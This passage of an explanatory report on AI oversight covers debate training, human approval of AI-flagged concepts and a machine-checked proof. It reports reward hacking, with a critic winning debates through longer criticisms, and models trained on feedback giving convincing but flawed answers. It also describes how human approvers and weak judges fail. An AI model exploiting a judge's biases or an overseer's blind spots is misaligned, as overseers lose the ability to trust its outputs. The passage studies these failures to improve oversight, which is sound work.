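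Training with debate reduced the problem. The model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read a criticism before deciding. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without debate, 74.7 per cent with it and 77.3 per cent when training on the true answers, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which is more important because developers without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

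Debate had its own form of reward hacking, however. In early experiments, the critic won almost every time by writing longer criticisms, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words.

The judge in this study was a language model, and people might make different mistakes. But Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback could also encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Selecting for persuasiveness alone can have a similar effect. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of several arguments from a single adviser, but more accurate when they chose more persuasive arguments for both sides of a debate.

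This objection applies mainly to feedback that developers use repeatedly as a reward. It applies less to the crowd workers' deletions because the religion classifier was trained on labelled messages and was not rewarded for displaying words that the workers liked.

### Approving an AI's flags

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of concepts by hand, so an AI might flag the suspicious ones, and a person could then approve or reject each flag. In CBDebug, GPT-3.5-turbo's choices worked about as well as the students', so an AI can evidently do some of this work, but the person's approval then guarantees less than it may seem to.

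Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts, of which 30 are harmful. An AI flags 24 of the harmful ones and 16 harmless ones. Even if a person judges all 40 flags perfectly, six harmful concepts remain, and her approval is not evidence about them. If she also checked a random 100 of the 960 unflagged concepts, she would have slightly less than an even chance of finding any of the six.

People don't judge flags perfectly, either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer and had a single adviser argue against them ended up right in only 49.3 per cent of 140 sessions.

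*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, which is when the researchers most needed people's own judgement, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

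It may help to show people the evidence without the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written text. Seeing an AI's label, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much, while seeing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The equivalent for a flagged concept would be to show pictures that score high and low on it before revealing that the AI considers it harmful.

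A second AI could argue against each flag, but it isn't safe to have a weaker model judge the dispute instead of the person. Carro and colleagues found that debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but reduced the small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Developers could also plant known faults, as Adebayo and colleagues did with dog photographs, and count how many neither the AI nor the person catches. This would estimate how many similar faults they miss, but not how many unfamiliar ones.

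A person's approval is most valuable when it draws on information the AI cannot access, such as where the model will be used. Otherwise, it shows only that the person did not object to the flags on the screen.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so no one had to read all of it or find it convincing.

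People did have to agree that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

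Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes another check, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein was also writing an explanation for human readers. The 22 November version had 265 pages but still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before this explanation was complete.

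Such a checker rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks, which removes the problem of plausible but false reasons. But it doesn't make the oversight suitable for lay people. A valid proof of the wrong statement would have been useless, and it took experts in Lean and number theory to judge whether the statement was right.

People can use this approach for an oversight task if they can write down exactly what they want and a program can check a proof of it. Some claims about software qualify, such as the claim that a sorting program always returns its list in the right order. In other tasks, a program can do only part of the work. In the debates about stories, a program could confirm that a quotation was genuine, but the judge had to decide whether it supported the answer.

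Concept editing also allows only partial checks. In a strict bottleneck model, it is easy to prove that the label no longer depends on the "grass" score once all the weights on that score are zero. But proving that the model ignores grass itself would require a formal, pixel-level definition of grass, and nobody has one that matches what people mean by the word. The proof would also have to cover every other score that might carry information about grass.

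Kenton and colleagues mention summarising long documents, open-ended research and balancing conflicting values as tasks for which developers have no answer key. A program can check whether every figure in a summary appears in the original document, but someone still has to judge whether the summary leaves out anything important.
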